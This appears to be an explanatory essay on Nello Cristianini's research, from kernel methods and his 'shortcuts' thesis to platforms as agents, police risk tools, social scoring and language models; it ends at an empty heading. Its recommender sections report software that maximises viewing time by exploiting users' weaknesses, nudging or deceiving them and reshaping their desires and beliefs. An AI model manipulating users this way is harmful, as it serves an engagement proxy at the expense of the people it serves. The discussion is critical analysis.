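# Nello Cristianini on why intelligent machines do not think like us

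## From kernel methods to the three shortcuts, 1998 to 2021

Nello Cristianini (born 1968 in Gorizia, Italy) is professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath. He became known for mathematical work on machine learning, in which a program acquires a skill by fitting a model to examples. Later he studied what kind of intelligence such programs have and how they affect their users. His profile at The Conversation lists a physics degree from Trieste, a master's degree from Royal Holloway in London, a doctorate from Bristol and a post as associate professor of statistics at the University of California, Davis. According to the lecture archive VideoLectures, he took up a chair at Bristol in March 2006. He moved from there to Bath.

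In his books for general readers, Cristianini claims that intelligent machines do not think like people and do not need to. He came to this view as a researcher in the field, where around 2000 he was helping to build methods that find regularities in data without any theory of what the data mean. His 2019 essay on the "shortcuts" of AI is partly an account of what he and his colleagues had been doing.

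### Support vector machines and kernels

A support vector machine is an algorithm that learns to sort items into two classes. In the conference tutorial *Support Vector and Kernel Machines*, Cristianini (2001) traced it to a 1992 paper by Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik. The algorithm treats each item as a point in space, given by a list of numbers such as the word counts of an email. Given emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, it looks for a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a "hyperplane" in more) that separates the spam from the rest. Usually many boundaries would work, and the algorithm picks the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples on either side.

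Each example is a point xᵢ with a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and the boundary is the set of points where w·x + b = 0. The algorithm minimises the squared length of w while keeping yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example. The margin then equals 1/‖w‖, so the shortest w gives the widest margin. Where no flat boundary separates the classes, a "soft margin" version lets some examples violate the condition but adds a penalty for them to the quantity it minimises.

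Lodhi, Saunders and colleagues, including Cristianini, stressed in *Text Classification using String Kernels* (2002) that the performance of the widest-margin boundary does not depend on the number of dimensions. The algorithm can therefore work in spaces with very many dimensions without overfitting, or mistaking chance features of its examples for general patterns.

Kernels use this freedom. Suppose that one class of points lies inside a circle around the origin and the other class outside it. No straight line separates them. Moving each point (x₁, x₂) to (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) in three dimensions turns the circle x₁² + x₂² = r² into part of a flat plane, because x₁² and x₂² are now coordinates. That plane separates the classes. The algorithm needs only the dot products between the moved points, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. A kernel is a function k(x, z)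 that gives these dot products directly from the original points, so the algorithm never has to compute the new positions.

One example is the kernel k(x, z) = (x·z)², with x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1). The dot product is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5, and its square is 25. Without the kernel, we would first map x to (1, 2√2, 4) and z to (9, 3√2, 1), whose dot product is also 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. The saving is trivial with two coordinates, but with 1,000, each mapped point has 500,500 coordinates, while the kernel still takes one dot product of length 1,000 and one squaring. The popular Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), corresponds to a space of infinitely many dimensions, so no computer could write out the mapped points.

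Once trained, the machine classifies a new item x by the sign of

Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b.

Each training example adds to the score for its own label in proportion to its weight αᵢ and its similarity to x. Often the only nonzero weights belong to the examples nearest the boundary, the "support vectors" that give the method its name. The machine relies only on labels and similarities, and the formula contains no definition of spam.

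Cristianini and the computer scientist John Shawe-Taylor wrote two books that became the standard monographs on kernel methods. *An Introduction to Support Vector Machines* (2000) brought the statistical theory, the optimisation and the kernels together in one volume while the field was still young, and papers from the following years cite it for the basics. *Kernel Methods for Pattern Analysis* (2004) expanded the scope from one algorithm to a family. Any method that uses its data only through dot products can use a kernel, so a biologist could design a similarity function for proteins and use it with existing algorithms for classification, clustering or regression. Together, the two books have been cited about 21,000 times.

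### Where the similarity comes from

Some early tests of support vector machines came from biology. In *Knowledge-based analysis of microarray gene expression data by using support vector machines*, Brown, Grundy and colleagues (2000) trained them on measurements of gene activity in yeast, using the known functions of some genes as labels. The support vector machines identified genes with a common function better than the other supervised methods tried, and the team then predicted roles for genes whose functions were unknown.

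Furey, Cristianini and colleagues (2000), in *Support vector machine classification and validation of cancer tissue samples*, worked on a harder problem. They had 31 tissue samples, some of them ovarian tumours, with 97,802 measurements for each. They trained the machine on all samples but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every sample. The machine kept placing one "normal" sample far on the cancer side of the boundary, and when the researchers investigated, they found it was a mislabelled tumour. They still made only modest claims for the method. After they corrected the label and removed an outlier, one setting classified every sample correctly, but most settings made at least four mistakes, and variants of the much simpler perceptron algorithm did about as well.

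Text, unlike gene measurements, does not arrive as numbers, so somebody has to decide what makes two documents alike. Lodhi and colleagues treated a document as a string of characters. Their kernel measures how similar two documents are by the subsequences of k characters they share, where the characters must be in order but need not be adjacent. A decay factor λ between 0 and 1 gives less weight to subsequences that span more text. With k = 2, the word "cat" contains c-a and a-t, which span two characters and weigh λ² each, and c-t, which spans three and weighs λ³. "Car" contains c-a, a-r and c-r. The words share only c-a, so the kernel gives λ² × λ² = λ⁴. Dividing by the value that each word has with itself, 2λ⁴ + λ⁶, gives 1/(2 + λ²), or about 0.44 when λ is 0.5. Whole documents have a huge number of possible subsequences, but a recursive calculation finds the total without listing them.

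A support vector machine with this kernel sorted 470 Reuters news stories by topic better than one that compared word counts. For stories about corporate acquisitions, its best F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was 0.882, against 0.802 for word counts. Counting runs of adjacent characters also reached 0.882, so allowing gaps added little. The program could distinguish stories about takeovers from stories about corn using no knowledge of English except a list of common words, which the researchers removed from the text beforehand.

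A designer still had to pick a kernel, usually by trial and error. In 2001 Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, proposed a way to score the choice before any training:

A(K, y) = ⟨K, yyᵀ⟩ / (m √⟨K, K⟩).

Here m is the number of examples and K is the table of kernel values for every pair of them. The ideal kernel, yyᵀ, has +1 for each pair in the same class and −1 for each pair in different classes. The brackets mean multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding up the results. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as vectors, and it reaches 1 when the kernel agrees perfectly with the labels. The team proved that the score on a sample is exponentially unlikely to be far from its expected value.

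They then adjusted kernels to raise the alignment score, with mixed results. On breast cancer data with half the examples labelled, alignment on the unlabelled half rose from 0.084 to 0.181. With only a fifth labelled, alignment rose from 0.072 to 0.273 on the labelled examples but fell from 0.081 to 0.034 on the rest, because the adjusted kernel had fitted the quirks of a small sample.

Lanckriet, Cristianini and colleagues (2004), in *Learning the Kernel Matrix with Semidefinite Programming*, used the data to choose the kernel. They combined several candidate kernels, as in K = μ₁K₁ + μ₂K₂ + μ₃K₃, and searched for the weights that best separated the labelled examples, for instance by the widest margin. They showed that this search is a convex problem, so a computer cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. On standard test sets, the combined kernel roughly matched a Gaussian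 kernel that they had tuned by repeated trials. It classified 84.8% of the heart disease data correctly, against 83.9% for the Gaussian kernel, and 95.5% of the breast cancer data, against 96.7%. The comparison somewhat favoured the combined kernel, since its weights also drew on the unlabelled test points. Others later improved on the method. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) describes a centred version of the alignment score, which produced better classifiers than the 2004 method.

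Lanckriet and colleagues said their goal was "learning systems that require as little intervention as possible" from a human user. People had still designed the string kernel's measure of similarity by hand. Three years of work on alignment and kernel learning made it possible to also learn part of that measure from data.

### Newspapers as data

At Bristol, Cristianini applied statistical methods to the content of news. He and his colleagues assembled 35.9 million articles, or 28.6 billion words, for their paper *Content analysis of 150 years of British periodicals* (Lansdall-Welfare, Sudhahar et al., 2017). The articles came from 120 regional and local newspapers published between 1800 and 1950, about 14% of all British regional titles of the period. The basic method was to count how often a word or phrase occurred in a year and divide by the total number of words in that year.

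By this measure, electricity overtook steam in 1898, and trains overtook horses only in 1902, about sixty years after the railway age began. Wars, coronations and epidemics produced sharp peaks, which a similar analysis of digitised books had blurred. Men appeared more often than women throughout, though the gap slowly narrowed.

The researchers had to read the articles to find out what their counts meant. They tracked the phrase "the economy" as a sign that people had begun to think of the economy as a thing in itself, but the articles that used it in 1922 and 1932 were about the need for savings. In the University of Bristol's *What did Big Data find when it analysed 150 years of British history?*, Lansdall-Welfare went further and said that machines would never take over the work of understanding what such findings imply for people.

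### The three shortcuts

In *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence*, Cristianini (2019) asked what drawbacks this way of working had. The essay appeared in 2021 in the MIT Press volume *Machines We Trust*, and he later centred a book, *The Shortcut* (2023), on the same term. A shortcut, in his sense, is a design choice that bypassed a hard problem of AI and still produced a useful system.

According to Cristianini, the pioneers of AI expected to discover the principles of language or vision first and then build machines on them, much as space engineers start from the laws of physics. Decades of this work produced no viable translation or vision systems. From the late 1990s, researchers in one area after another stopped looking for the principles and tried only to reproduce the behaviour. Cristianini calls the result data-driven AI, because its behaviour comes from statistical patterns in large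 amounts of data rather than from rules or theories that people wrote. He describes the change as a paradigm shift in the sense of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, a change in the success stories from which a community learns what good work looks like. Three decisions brought about the shift, and each removed work that the previous one had still required.

Using statistical correlation in place of theory let researchers build systems for tasks whose rules nobody could write down. People recognise a cat or a well-formed sentence without being able to say how. Cristianini's example is machine translation. Early systems relied on elaborate rules of syntax and meaning. By 2009, as the Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira described it, statistical systems consisted mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases, with general rules only where these worked better, as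 for dates and numbers. The statistical approach produced working products such as translation, handwriting recognition, spam filters and spelling correction. A problem arose later, when such systems began to make decisions about people, because stored correlations do not explain why a program decided as it did. Cristianini points out that Europeans had by then acquired a legal right to such an explanation. He suggests that lawmakers could require interpretable models for some consequential decisions, even where these are less accurate.

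Good training examples are expensive. Drug companies spend heavily on clean trial data, and labelling the parts of speech in a text takes skilled annotators, who often disagree. AI researchers avoided this expense by using data "from the wild", which already existed as a by-product of something else, such as the many bilingual texts produced by translators and the photographs on the web. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning inside many programs, also come from ordinary text. An algorithm computes them from the words that appear near each word. An algorithm that learns the meaning of "nurse" or "pilot" from everyday use will also pick up people's assumptions about the sex of nurses and pilots, and in 2017 researchers reported both gender and racial bias in embeddings. Cristianini connects this to research on the media, including the newspaper study, where men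 outnumber women for a century and a half. His remedy is to treat training data as a "data supply chain", with certificates of origin and rules about which data may be used for which purpose.

Even with free data, designers still had to find out what each user wanted. They could ask, but many users would not bother to answer and often did not know. So designers watched what people did and took that as the answer. This practice, known as implicit feedback, made personalised services cheap. In 1996 Justin Boyan, Dayne Freitag and Thorsten Joachims built a search engine that recorded which results people followed instead of asking for ratings. They reasoned that someone who clicks on a result after reading its summary has probably found something relevant. Amazon's "people who bought this also bought" applied the same idea to shopping.

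It also replaced what designers cared about with an imperfect proxy, since people click on things they would not endorse on reflection. A recommender system (software that chooses which items to show each user) that receives only clicks cannot distinguish interest from compulsion. Cristianini warns that designers may have built agents that specialise in finding and exploiting the weaknesses of individual users. He would limit some services to learning from what users tell them directly and voluntarily.

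In a footnote he adds that researchers can define the alignment of two learning tasks formally, and he cites his own 2001 kernel paper. Computing that alignment requires the correct labels. This is a problem for recommender systems, because the correct labels would be what users really want, and nobody recorded that.

Cristianini coined the term "ethical debt" for the overall situation. Software engineers speak of technical debt when they take a quick solution now and will have to do more work later to put a proper one in place. With ethical debt, the later work is repairing harm to people's privacy, fair treatment, autonomy or ability to get an explanation.

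### Do the harms follow from the shortcuts?

The essay's thesis is that bias, opacity and manipulation in AI systems all result from the same choices that made AI succeed, so no small repair can remove these harms.

The case is strongest for implicit feedback. A recommender that learns from clicks alone has no other evidence of what its user wants, and collecting more clicks will not provide any. But using clicks as a proxy is not enough to cause harm. By Cristianini's own account, search engines used clicks first, and the trouble grew as companies moved from finding what users asked for to steering what they would do next. The business changed in that move, while the techniques stayed nearly the same. A company could still record behaviour but train its system towards something other than engagement, and the main obstacle is commercial.

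The thesis holds in part for data from the wild. The word statistics that link nurses to hospitals are of the same kind as those that link nurses to women, so an algorithm cannot separate knowledge from prejudice by their form. But data made to order would carry the prejudices of whoever made them. Cristianini had also co-written a 2018 paper with Adam Sutton and Lansdall-Welfare on measuring and removing bias in embeddings, and such work makes sense only if engineers can reduce the harm while keeping the data. Some data from the wild, such as a log of last night's searches, invade people's privacy, but a corpus of Victorian newspapers does not. The essay's privacy scandals, such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data to target electoral advertising, come from collecting data on personal behaviour, which a spelling corrector that learns from found text does not need.

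Replacing theory with correlation does not by itself make a system opaque. A support vector machine with a linear kernel on word counts uses only correlation, yet it assigns every word a weight that anyone can inspect. A large causal simulation of the climate or an economy can be much harder to follow. Models become hard to explain because of their size and form. Cristianini conflates two choices here. He describes the shortcut in one passage as using correlation instead of causation, and in another as using machine learning instead of modelling, but designers can make either choice without the other.

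The idea of a debt also fits this case badly. A programmer in technical debt knows roughly what the proper solution would be and has put it off. In the late 1990s nobody had a theory of language or vision good enough to build on, and Cristianini concedes that the old route shows no sign of working now. If there was no other way to build a translator, it had to be opaque, and researchers were not putting off a better solution they already knew about.

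Cristianini is more cautious about remedies than the word "debt" might suggest. He expects every remedy to reduce accuracy, cost money or be less convenient. He thinks society is unlikely to give up black-box systems, and suspects that some solutions will have to come from different business models. In AIhub's *Shortcuts to artificial intelligence* (2020), a short version of the essay, he repeats that methods which are "perfectly innocuous in a certain domain" can become a problem in another. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the harms result directly from the shortcuts, but it is more practical for regulators, who can restrict the use of click logs in a video feed and still allow it in a library catalogue.

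## The Shortcut and online platforms as intelligent agents, 2018 to 2023

In his essay on shortcuts, Cristianini explained how researchers came to build useful machines without a theory of the tasks the machines performed. In *The Shortcut: Why Intelligent Machines Do Not Think Like Us* (2023), he asks what kind of intelligence they had built. The book draws on about five years of papers in which he and his colleagues treated online platforms as agents with goals of their own.

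### Intelligence without human thought

In *To understand AI's problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it*, a summary of the book's main ideas, Cristianini (2023) starts his argument by defining intelligence as "the ability to do the right thing in unfamiliar situations". This definition concerns what a system does and leaves open how it does it, so a chicken that crosses a road safely is intelligent, and human intelligence is one variety among many.

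Cristianini's next premise, from the shortcuts essay, is that today's machines get their abilities from statistical patterns in data. In AIhub's *Interview with Nello Cristianini* (2023), he sums this up as "knowing what to do, and not knowing why". A phone can guess the next word of a message without understanding what its owner wants to achieve. Cristianini concludes that machines can act intelligently without thinking as we do, and that we should not necessarily expect them to develop some form of consciousness.

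This conclusion also depends on the premise that human thought works differently from the machines' pattern-finding. Cristianini supports that premise by pointing out that researchers had given up trying to copy people. But a learning system could arrive at something like human thought even if nobody aimed for it. Researchers have to examine the systems themselves to find out whether this has happened.

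The computing pioneer Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computer could only "do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Cristianini counters this reassuring claim with AlphaGo, a program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. In 2016 it defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It had played more games than a person could play in a lifetime, and its makers could neither beat it nor explain how it won.

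Lovelace was still right in one sense, since programmers had specified every step of AlphaGo's learning procedure. But her remark also implies that people must know how to do a task before a machine can do it, and AlphaGo is a counterexample to that.

A common objection is that behaviour alone is not enough to define intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block argued this in 1981 by imagining a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. It would talk as well as a person, but only by looking up answers, and Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. An earlier definition of Cristianini's is even more open to this objection. Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021), in *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, called a system intelligent if it makes informed choices that achieve a goal better than random choices would, a standard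 that a thermostat meets.

Cristianini's writings contain a partial reply. He treats intelligence as something biologists find in many animals, so a definition requiring humanlike thought would exclude too much. He also does not claim that intelligent machines are conscious. The 2023 definition requires success in unfamiliar situations. A thermostat rarely faces these, and Block's machine never does, because its makers listed every conversation in advance. A recommender faces one when it suggests a new book to a customer.

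This reply works, but it makes intelligence a matter of degree, so calling a recommender intelligent tells us little unless we know how unfamiliar a situation it can handle. Cristianini's account of online platforms still holds despite the objection, because it depends only on the weaker idea of a system that pursues a goal.

### Platforms as agents

A social machine is a machine in which people perform some of the tasks. Assembly lines and bureaucracies are old examples. On an online platform, software connects the participants and limits what they can do.

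Cristianini and colleagues give three conditions for such a machine to count as an agent with a goal. It must be able to choose between actions that affect its surroundings. It must be autonomous, so that its internal state and its interactions with its surroundings determine each choice, rather than an outside controller. Its choices must also bring about some outcome more reliably than random choices would, which normally requires it to sense its surroundings. Someone else may set the overall goal. They note that all American eels migrate to the Sargasso Sea, but each eel still chooses its own movements.

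Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where customers pay people to do small online tasks, usually fails the test of autonomy because the customers specify the tasks. The ESP game passes the test. Its software shows the same picture to two strangers who cannot communicate and rewards them if they type the same word, so their best strategy is to type the most obvious description. The players want points, but together they produce accurate labels. The game's inventors, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, estimated that 5,000 players could label more than 400 million images in a month.

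YouTube's recommender, together with its users, also qualifies as an intelligent agent. No user can steer it, because each person's clicks are a tiny part of the data. The company decides what the software should maximise and leaves it to select the videos. To reduce outrage on the platform, the company has to work out which rules and incentives for individuals would have that overall effect. Game theorists can solve this problem for auctions and a few other cases, but there is no general method.

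Facebook ran into this difficulty in 2018, when it changed its feed to favour posts that would start conversations between friends and relatives. Its researchers found that the change rewarded outrage, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 from internal documents. Operators can still change the objective, remove material or turn recommendations off. Cristianini and colleagues ask whether it is reasonable to expect a company to stop fake news on a system it cannot steer. But the company is at least responsible for choosing to run it.

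The authors also adopt the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's slogan, "the purpose of a system is what it does". Taken literally, this turns every side effect into a goal, so if a video site keeps teenagers awake, that is its purpose. We can separate goals from side effects by asking which outcome guides the system's choices. The software would try other videos if viewing time fell, but it would change nothing if teenagers slept better and watched just as much.

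### A recommender, step by step

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, describe a recommender as an agent whose reward depends on what a person does. In their idealised model, it picks the action a with the highest expected utility in the current state s:

EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) · U(a, s′).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes s′. P is the probability of each outcome, and U is its value to the software.

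Suppose a cyclist opens a video site to learn how to fix her brakes, and the site maximises viewing time. The software senses which videos she has watched and for how long, which suggestions she ignored, and how long ago she last watched something. It compares this record with those of similar users, and needs no knowledge of bicycles. It estimates a 50% chance that she will click on a six-minute repair lesson and a 40% chance that she will click on ten minutes of cycling crashes. If she watches whatever she clicks on to the end, the expected viewing time is 0.5 × 6 = 3 minutes for the lesson and 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes for the crashes, so the software puts the crashes first.

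The cyclist watches the crash videos, so the software raises its estimate for similar videos to 50%, or five minutes, and shows her more of them. The repair lesson would have met her need and ended the visit, which engineers call negative feedback. The crash videos create positive feedback, in which each round strengthens the next. The cyclist also learns that she enjoys them, so the next evening she opens the site with no repair in mind.

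Burr and colleagues call such lasting changes "second-order effects". Some alter what a person wants, in the worst case to the point of addiction. Others alter beliefs, for example when someone reads more and more partisan articles and mistakes the articles' view for general opinion. The software's objective includes neither kind of change.

The authors classify the more immediate kinds of influence by the part of the user's decision that they affect:

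- **Coercion** restricts the available options, as when a site forces people to watch an advertisement before a video.
- **Deception** gives people false beliefs about what an option will bring. Clickbait is an example.
- **Trading** offers people something they value, so that both sides gain.
- **Nudging** leaves the options and their costs nearly unchanged but exploits predictable habits of thought, for instance by preselecting an option.

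Nudges can also help people, as when a fitness tracker reminds its wearer of a bedtime she chose. But a good trade and an effective nudge both produce clicks, so a recommender that learns only from clicks will use whichever gets more.

### What machines can infer about people

Software can use information about a user's personality to tailor its influence. In experiments that Sandra Matz and colleagues published in 2017, advertisements matched to people's personality traits got up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than other versions. These increases are relative to very low rates. One of the campaigns reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. Burr and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call it clear evidence that software can significantly control behaviour.

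In *Can Machines Read our Minds?* (2019), Burr and Cristianini reviewed 26 studies of how well software can infer psychological traits and states from behaviour. Usually, a learning algorithm finds patterns linking people's recorded behaviour to their psychological test results, then uses those patterns to predict the results of people who never took the test. In the best-known study, Michal Kosinski and colleagues (2013) did this with the Facebook "likes" of 58,466 volunteers.

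| Data | What the researchers inferred | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook likes | Sexual orientation of men / women | AUC 0.88 / 0.75 |
| Facebook likes | Openness / conscientiousness | Correlation 0.43 / 0.29 |
| Facebook likes | Score on an intelligence test | Correlation 0.39 |
| Dating-site photographs | Sexual orientation of men / women | AUC 0.81 / 0.71 |
| Twitter hashtags | Political side of politicians / less political users | 91% / 68% correct |
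| Twitter activity | Depression, by questionnaire | About 70% correct |
| Typing | Mental / physical stress | AUC 0.75 / 0.625 |

AUC is the chance that the software ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A correlation of 0.43 means likes account for about 18% of the variation in openness. That is useful to an advertiser with millions of customers but predicts any one person's openness poorly.

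Some of the results were weak. Software that recognised 96% of facial expressions in one collection of photographs recognised only 65% in others. A classifier that used eye movements to infer openness did slightly worse than chance. Burr and Cristianini answer their title question with a qualified yes, and accept that many of the methods are too inaccurate for practical use. AIhub's *Can machines read our minds?* (2020), a summary of the paper, warns that combining sources could give a very accurate picture of a person. One study in the review combined computer logs, facial expressions, posture and heart rate, and its estimates of mental effort correlated at 0.84 with workers' own reports. But it relied on cameras and body sensors that an ordinary website does not have.

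Later work did not remove these doubts. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021) counts hundreds of such studies but says the methods' success is hard to judge. *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (2022) cites evidence that software can judge personality better than friends and family, and a review that puts the software's accuracy near the usual upper limit for predicting personality from behaviour. Both findings can be true because that limit is low and friends also make many mistakes.

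*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) reports an average correlation of about 0.29 between people's own personality scores and the guesses OpenAI's models made from their Facebook posts. These guesses were no better than those based on likes, but they took less work because the researchers did not have to train the models on anyone's test scores.

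### How much do recommenders change their users?

Burr and colleagues admitted in 2018 that there was too little research to say to what extent addiction to such technology was a real problem. At the launch of *The Shortcut*, Cristianini still wanted researchers to establish the facts about recommenders before lawmakers regulated them. Large experiments have since tested part of the theory, mostly its claims about political beliefs.

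Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election and published the results in *Science* in 2023. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In 2025 Naijia Liu and colleagues published four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a copy of YouTube's interface. Even heavily slanted recommendations had only limited short-term effects on opinions about policy.

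Other experiments did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. Showing people more or less hostile political content changed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In a seven-week experiment that Germain Gauthier and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, switching on X's algorithmic feed moved users towards more conservative positions on some issues, but switching it off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

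The X result fits Cristianini's feedback loop well, because the software changed the user's choices and the change persisted after its use ended. But the effects on opinion in these studies are mostly small or absent, and they differ between platforms. None of the experiments lasted long enough to test the effects of years of use.

There is better evidence for habit. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in 2022 that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, although they studied whole apps and did not isolate the recommender's effect. Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. Cristianini mentions Molly Russell, who died at 14. In 2022 a British coroner partly blamed her death on an algorithm that had shown her harmful material she had not asked for.

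### Decisions about people

Software can influence people's choices, and some of it also helps officials make decisions about them. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) proposes four benchmarks for such systems: accuracy, fairness, transparency and accountability, and privacy and free expression. These are meant to give the public good reasons to trust a system and practical ways to challenge it.

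Their case is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which the police in Durham, England, launched in 2017 to support custody decisions. It predicts whether, within two years, a suspect will commit a serious offence (high risk), a lesser one (moderate) or none (low). HART consists of 509 decision trees, each a series of if-then questions about 34 facts such as age, criminal record and postcode. Each tree produces a prediction, and HART uses the most common one.

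HART was right in 62.8% of 14,882 cases from 2013 that its developers had kept out of the training data. Scantamburlo and colleagues compare this with random guesses made in the same proportions as the real outcomes, which would be right 41% of the time (0.1186² + 0.4835² + 0.3979²). But calling everyone a moderate risk would be right 48% of the time, so HART's advantage is smaller than their comparison suggests.

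Labelling everyone moderate risk would also miss every serious offender, while HART identified 53% of them. But only 34% of the people HART labelled high risk went on to commit a serious offence. The police had chosen to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous people, a policy decision that appears in the software as a technical setting.

Fairness has several definitions, which can conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 80% of future reoffenders and 20% of the others in both groups, so its error rates are equal. In the first group it flags 40 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so 80% of its flags are correct. In the second it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so only half are correct. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can equalise all of these measures. HART's developers did not publish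 the separate figures for each group needed to check its fairness.

HART is also hard to make transparent, because it has nearly 4.5 million decision points. Scantamburlo and colleagues say that even a simple weighted sum could not properly explain a decision to the person it affects. That claim is too strong, since anyone can inspect the weights, as with a linear support vector machine. The researchers are right that publishing the source code would not help most people, and that revealing the factors could help some to game the system.

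The privacy and free expression benchmark concerns what data such tools may use. In New Orleans, police software searched social media for links to gang members. People who know this may stop posting or avoid certain contacts. Privacy can also conflict with fairness, because checking a tool for discrimination may require the sensitive data that privacy rules protect.

### Government by score

HART scores people after an arrest. In *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019) consider what would happen if governments scored everyone continuously. They start from a 2013 proposal by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who argued that feedback could regulate society better than rules and inspections, as when Uber removes drivers whom passengers rate badly. Such a system, like a thermostat, needs a clear target, constant measurement and a way to correct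 deviations. A government could use citizens' scores to reward or penalise them.

The paper's main warning is that the parts already exist. Uber tracks its drivers' trips and cancellations, and could suspend some whose rating fell below 4.6 out of 5. Germany's main credit score covers three quarters of the population, and landlords ask for it. Estonia links its citizens' public records through a single identity number for each person, but does not score them.

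In the Chinese county of Suining, officials gave each citizen 1,000 points, deducted 50 for drunk driving, sorted people into classes A to D and gave class A better access to jobs. They dropped the classes after state media criticised the scheme. The national system used blacklists instead of a score, and penalties included bans on travelling by high-speed train. O'Reilly's proposal would create an autonomous social machine, but Cristianini and Scantamburlo point out that the Chinese system was not one, because no algorithm generated the incentives.

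They expect a general score to produce feedback loops. If a person's friends affect her score, people will avoid those with low scores, who will then find it harder to raise them. Scores also replace the real goal with something easier to measure. Universities, for example, changed their policies to rise in the rankings, and academics wrote more papers, but of lower quality.

The authors think Europe is unlikely to adopt such a system openly, but could gradually end up with one as separate databases merge. They also describe a "gravitational pull" in which staying out of a voluntary scoring scheme becomes a greater disadvantage as more people join.

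Separate scoring systems will not inevitably be merged, because merging them takes legal permission as well as technology. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that score people on their social behaviour or personal traits if the scores lead to bad treatment in unrelated areas of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. This restricts the merging of scores that Cristianini and Scantamburlo feared, but ordinary credit scoring remains legal.

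## Whether language models understand: Machina sapiens and Forma mentis, 2024 to 2026

In November 2022, a few months before *The Shortcut* appeared, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Because a chatbot can discuss almost anything, while a recommender does one narrow job, it is harder to maintain that a chatbot acts intelligently without thinking. Cristianini addressed this problem in two short books from the Italian publisher il Mulino. *Machina sapiens* (2024, in English 2025) argues mostly from what language models can do, and *Forma mentis* (2026) argues mostly from what researchers have found inside them.

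### From missing words to a model of the world

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple numerical units with adjustable connections, that learns to predict missing or next words in text. It gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. The training program compares these probabilities with the real word, adjusts the connections slightly to make that word more probable next time, and repeats this over billions of examples. A second, much smaller round of training, on examples annotated by people, fits the model to a particular task. To write a reply, the model adds one word, or piece of a word, to the text and runs again on the longer version. Fontanin (2024), in *L'algoritmo, la scimmia e lo specchio*, a study of Cristianini's first two popular books, gives the example of GPT-3, which passes the text through 96 identical modules for each new piece.

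In *Machina Sapiens*, Cristianini (2025) argues that language models have gained "an understanding of the world and language" that lets them reason, plan and solve problems, although nobody programs grammar or geography into them. Language describes the world, so a program that estimates which sentences are plausible also estimates which situations are possible. For example, grammar alone is not enough to fill in the murderer's name on the last page of a detective story. Cristianini calls what the program learns a model of the world. In Fontanin's summary, such a model predicts reality without explaining it.

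He also stresses that many abilities emerged without anyone designing them, and he raises the possibility of a "critical mass", a size beyond which performance accelerates, as the Pirelli Foundation's *Machina sapiens vs Homo sapiens?* reports. Some of the apparent jumps come from how researchers score the models. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 59% of the time. Steady improvement can therefore look like a sudden new skill. The abilities still surprised the people who built the models, and Cristianini's argument depends on that surprise.

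The English subtitle says that the machines have passed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell them apart. Donghi (2024), in *Turing alle spalle*, quotes a post that the book uses as evidence of the mood at the time. In it, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in December 2023 that the test was behind us and nobody had noticed. Evidence from actual tests was then thin. Players of an online game who had two minutes to decide still recognised the bots 60% of the time. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a stricter test in 2025, with five-minute conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed, but much of its success depended on an instruction to play a certain kind of person. Judges took it for the human 73% of the time with that instruction and 36% of the time without it.

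Cristianini makes a separate, limited claim about understanding. In an interview that I Dialoghi di Trani (2024) reproduced, he said that the machines' understanding is different from ours and lacks consciousness, but produces valid solutions to the same problems. This claim can be tested by checking the solutions, but Ned Block's imaginary machine would pass the same test with its stored replies. The solutions were also often wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people tend to get wrong, GPT-4 answered 60% correctly against 94% for people, according to figures that Fontanin takes from the book. To answer Block, Cristianini needed evidence of how a model arrives at its answers.

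### What researchers found inside

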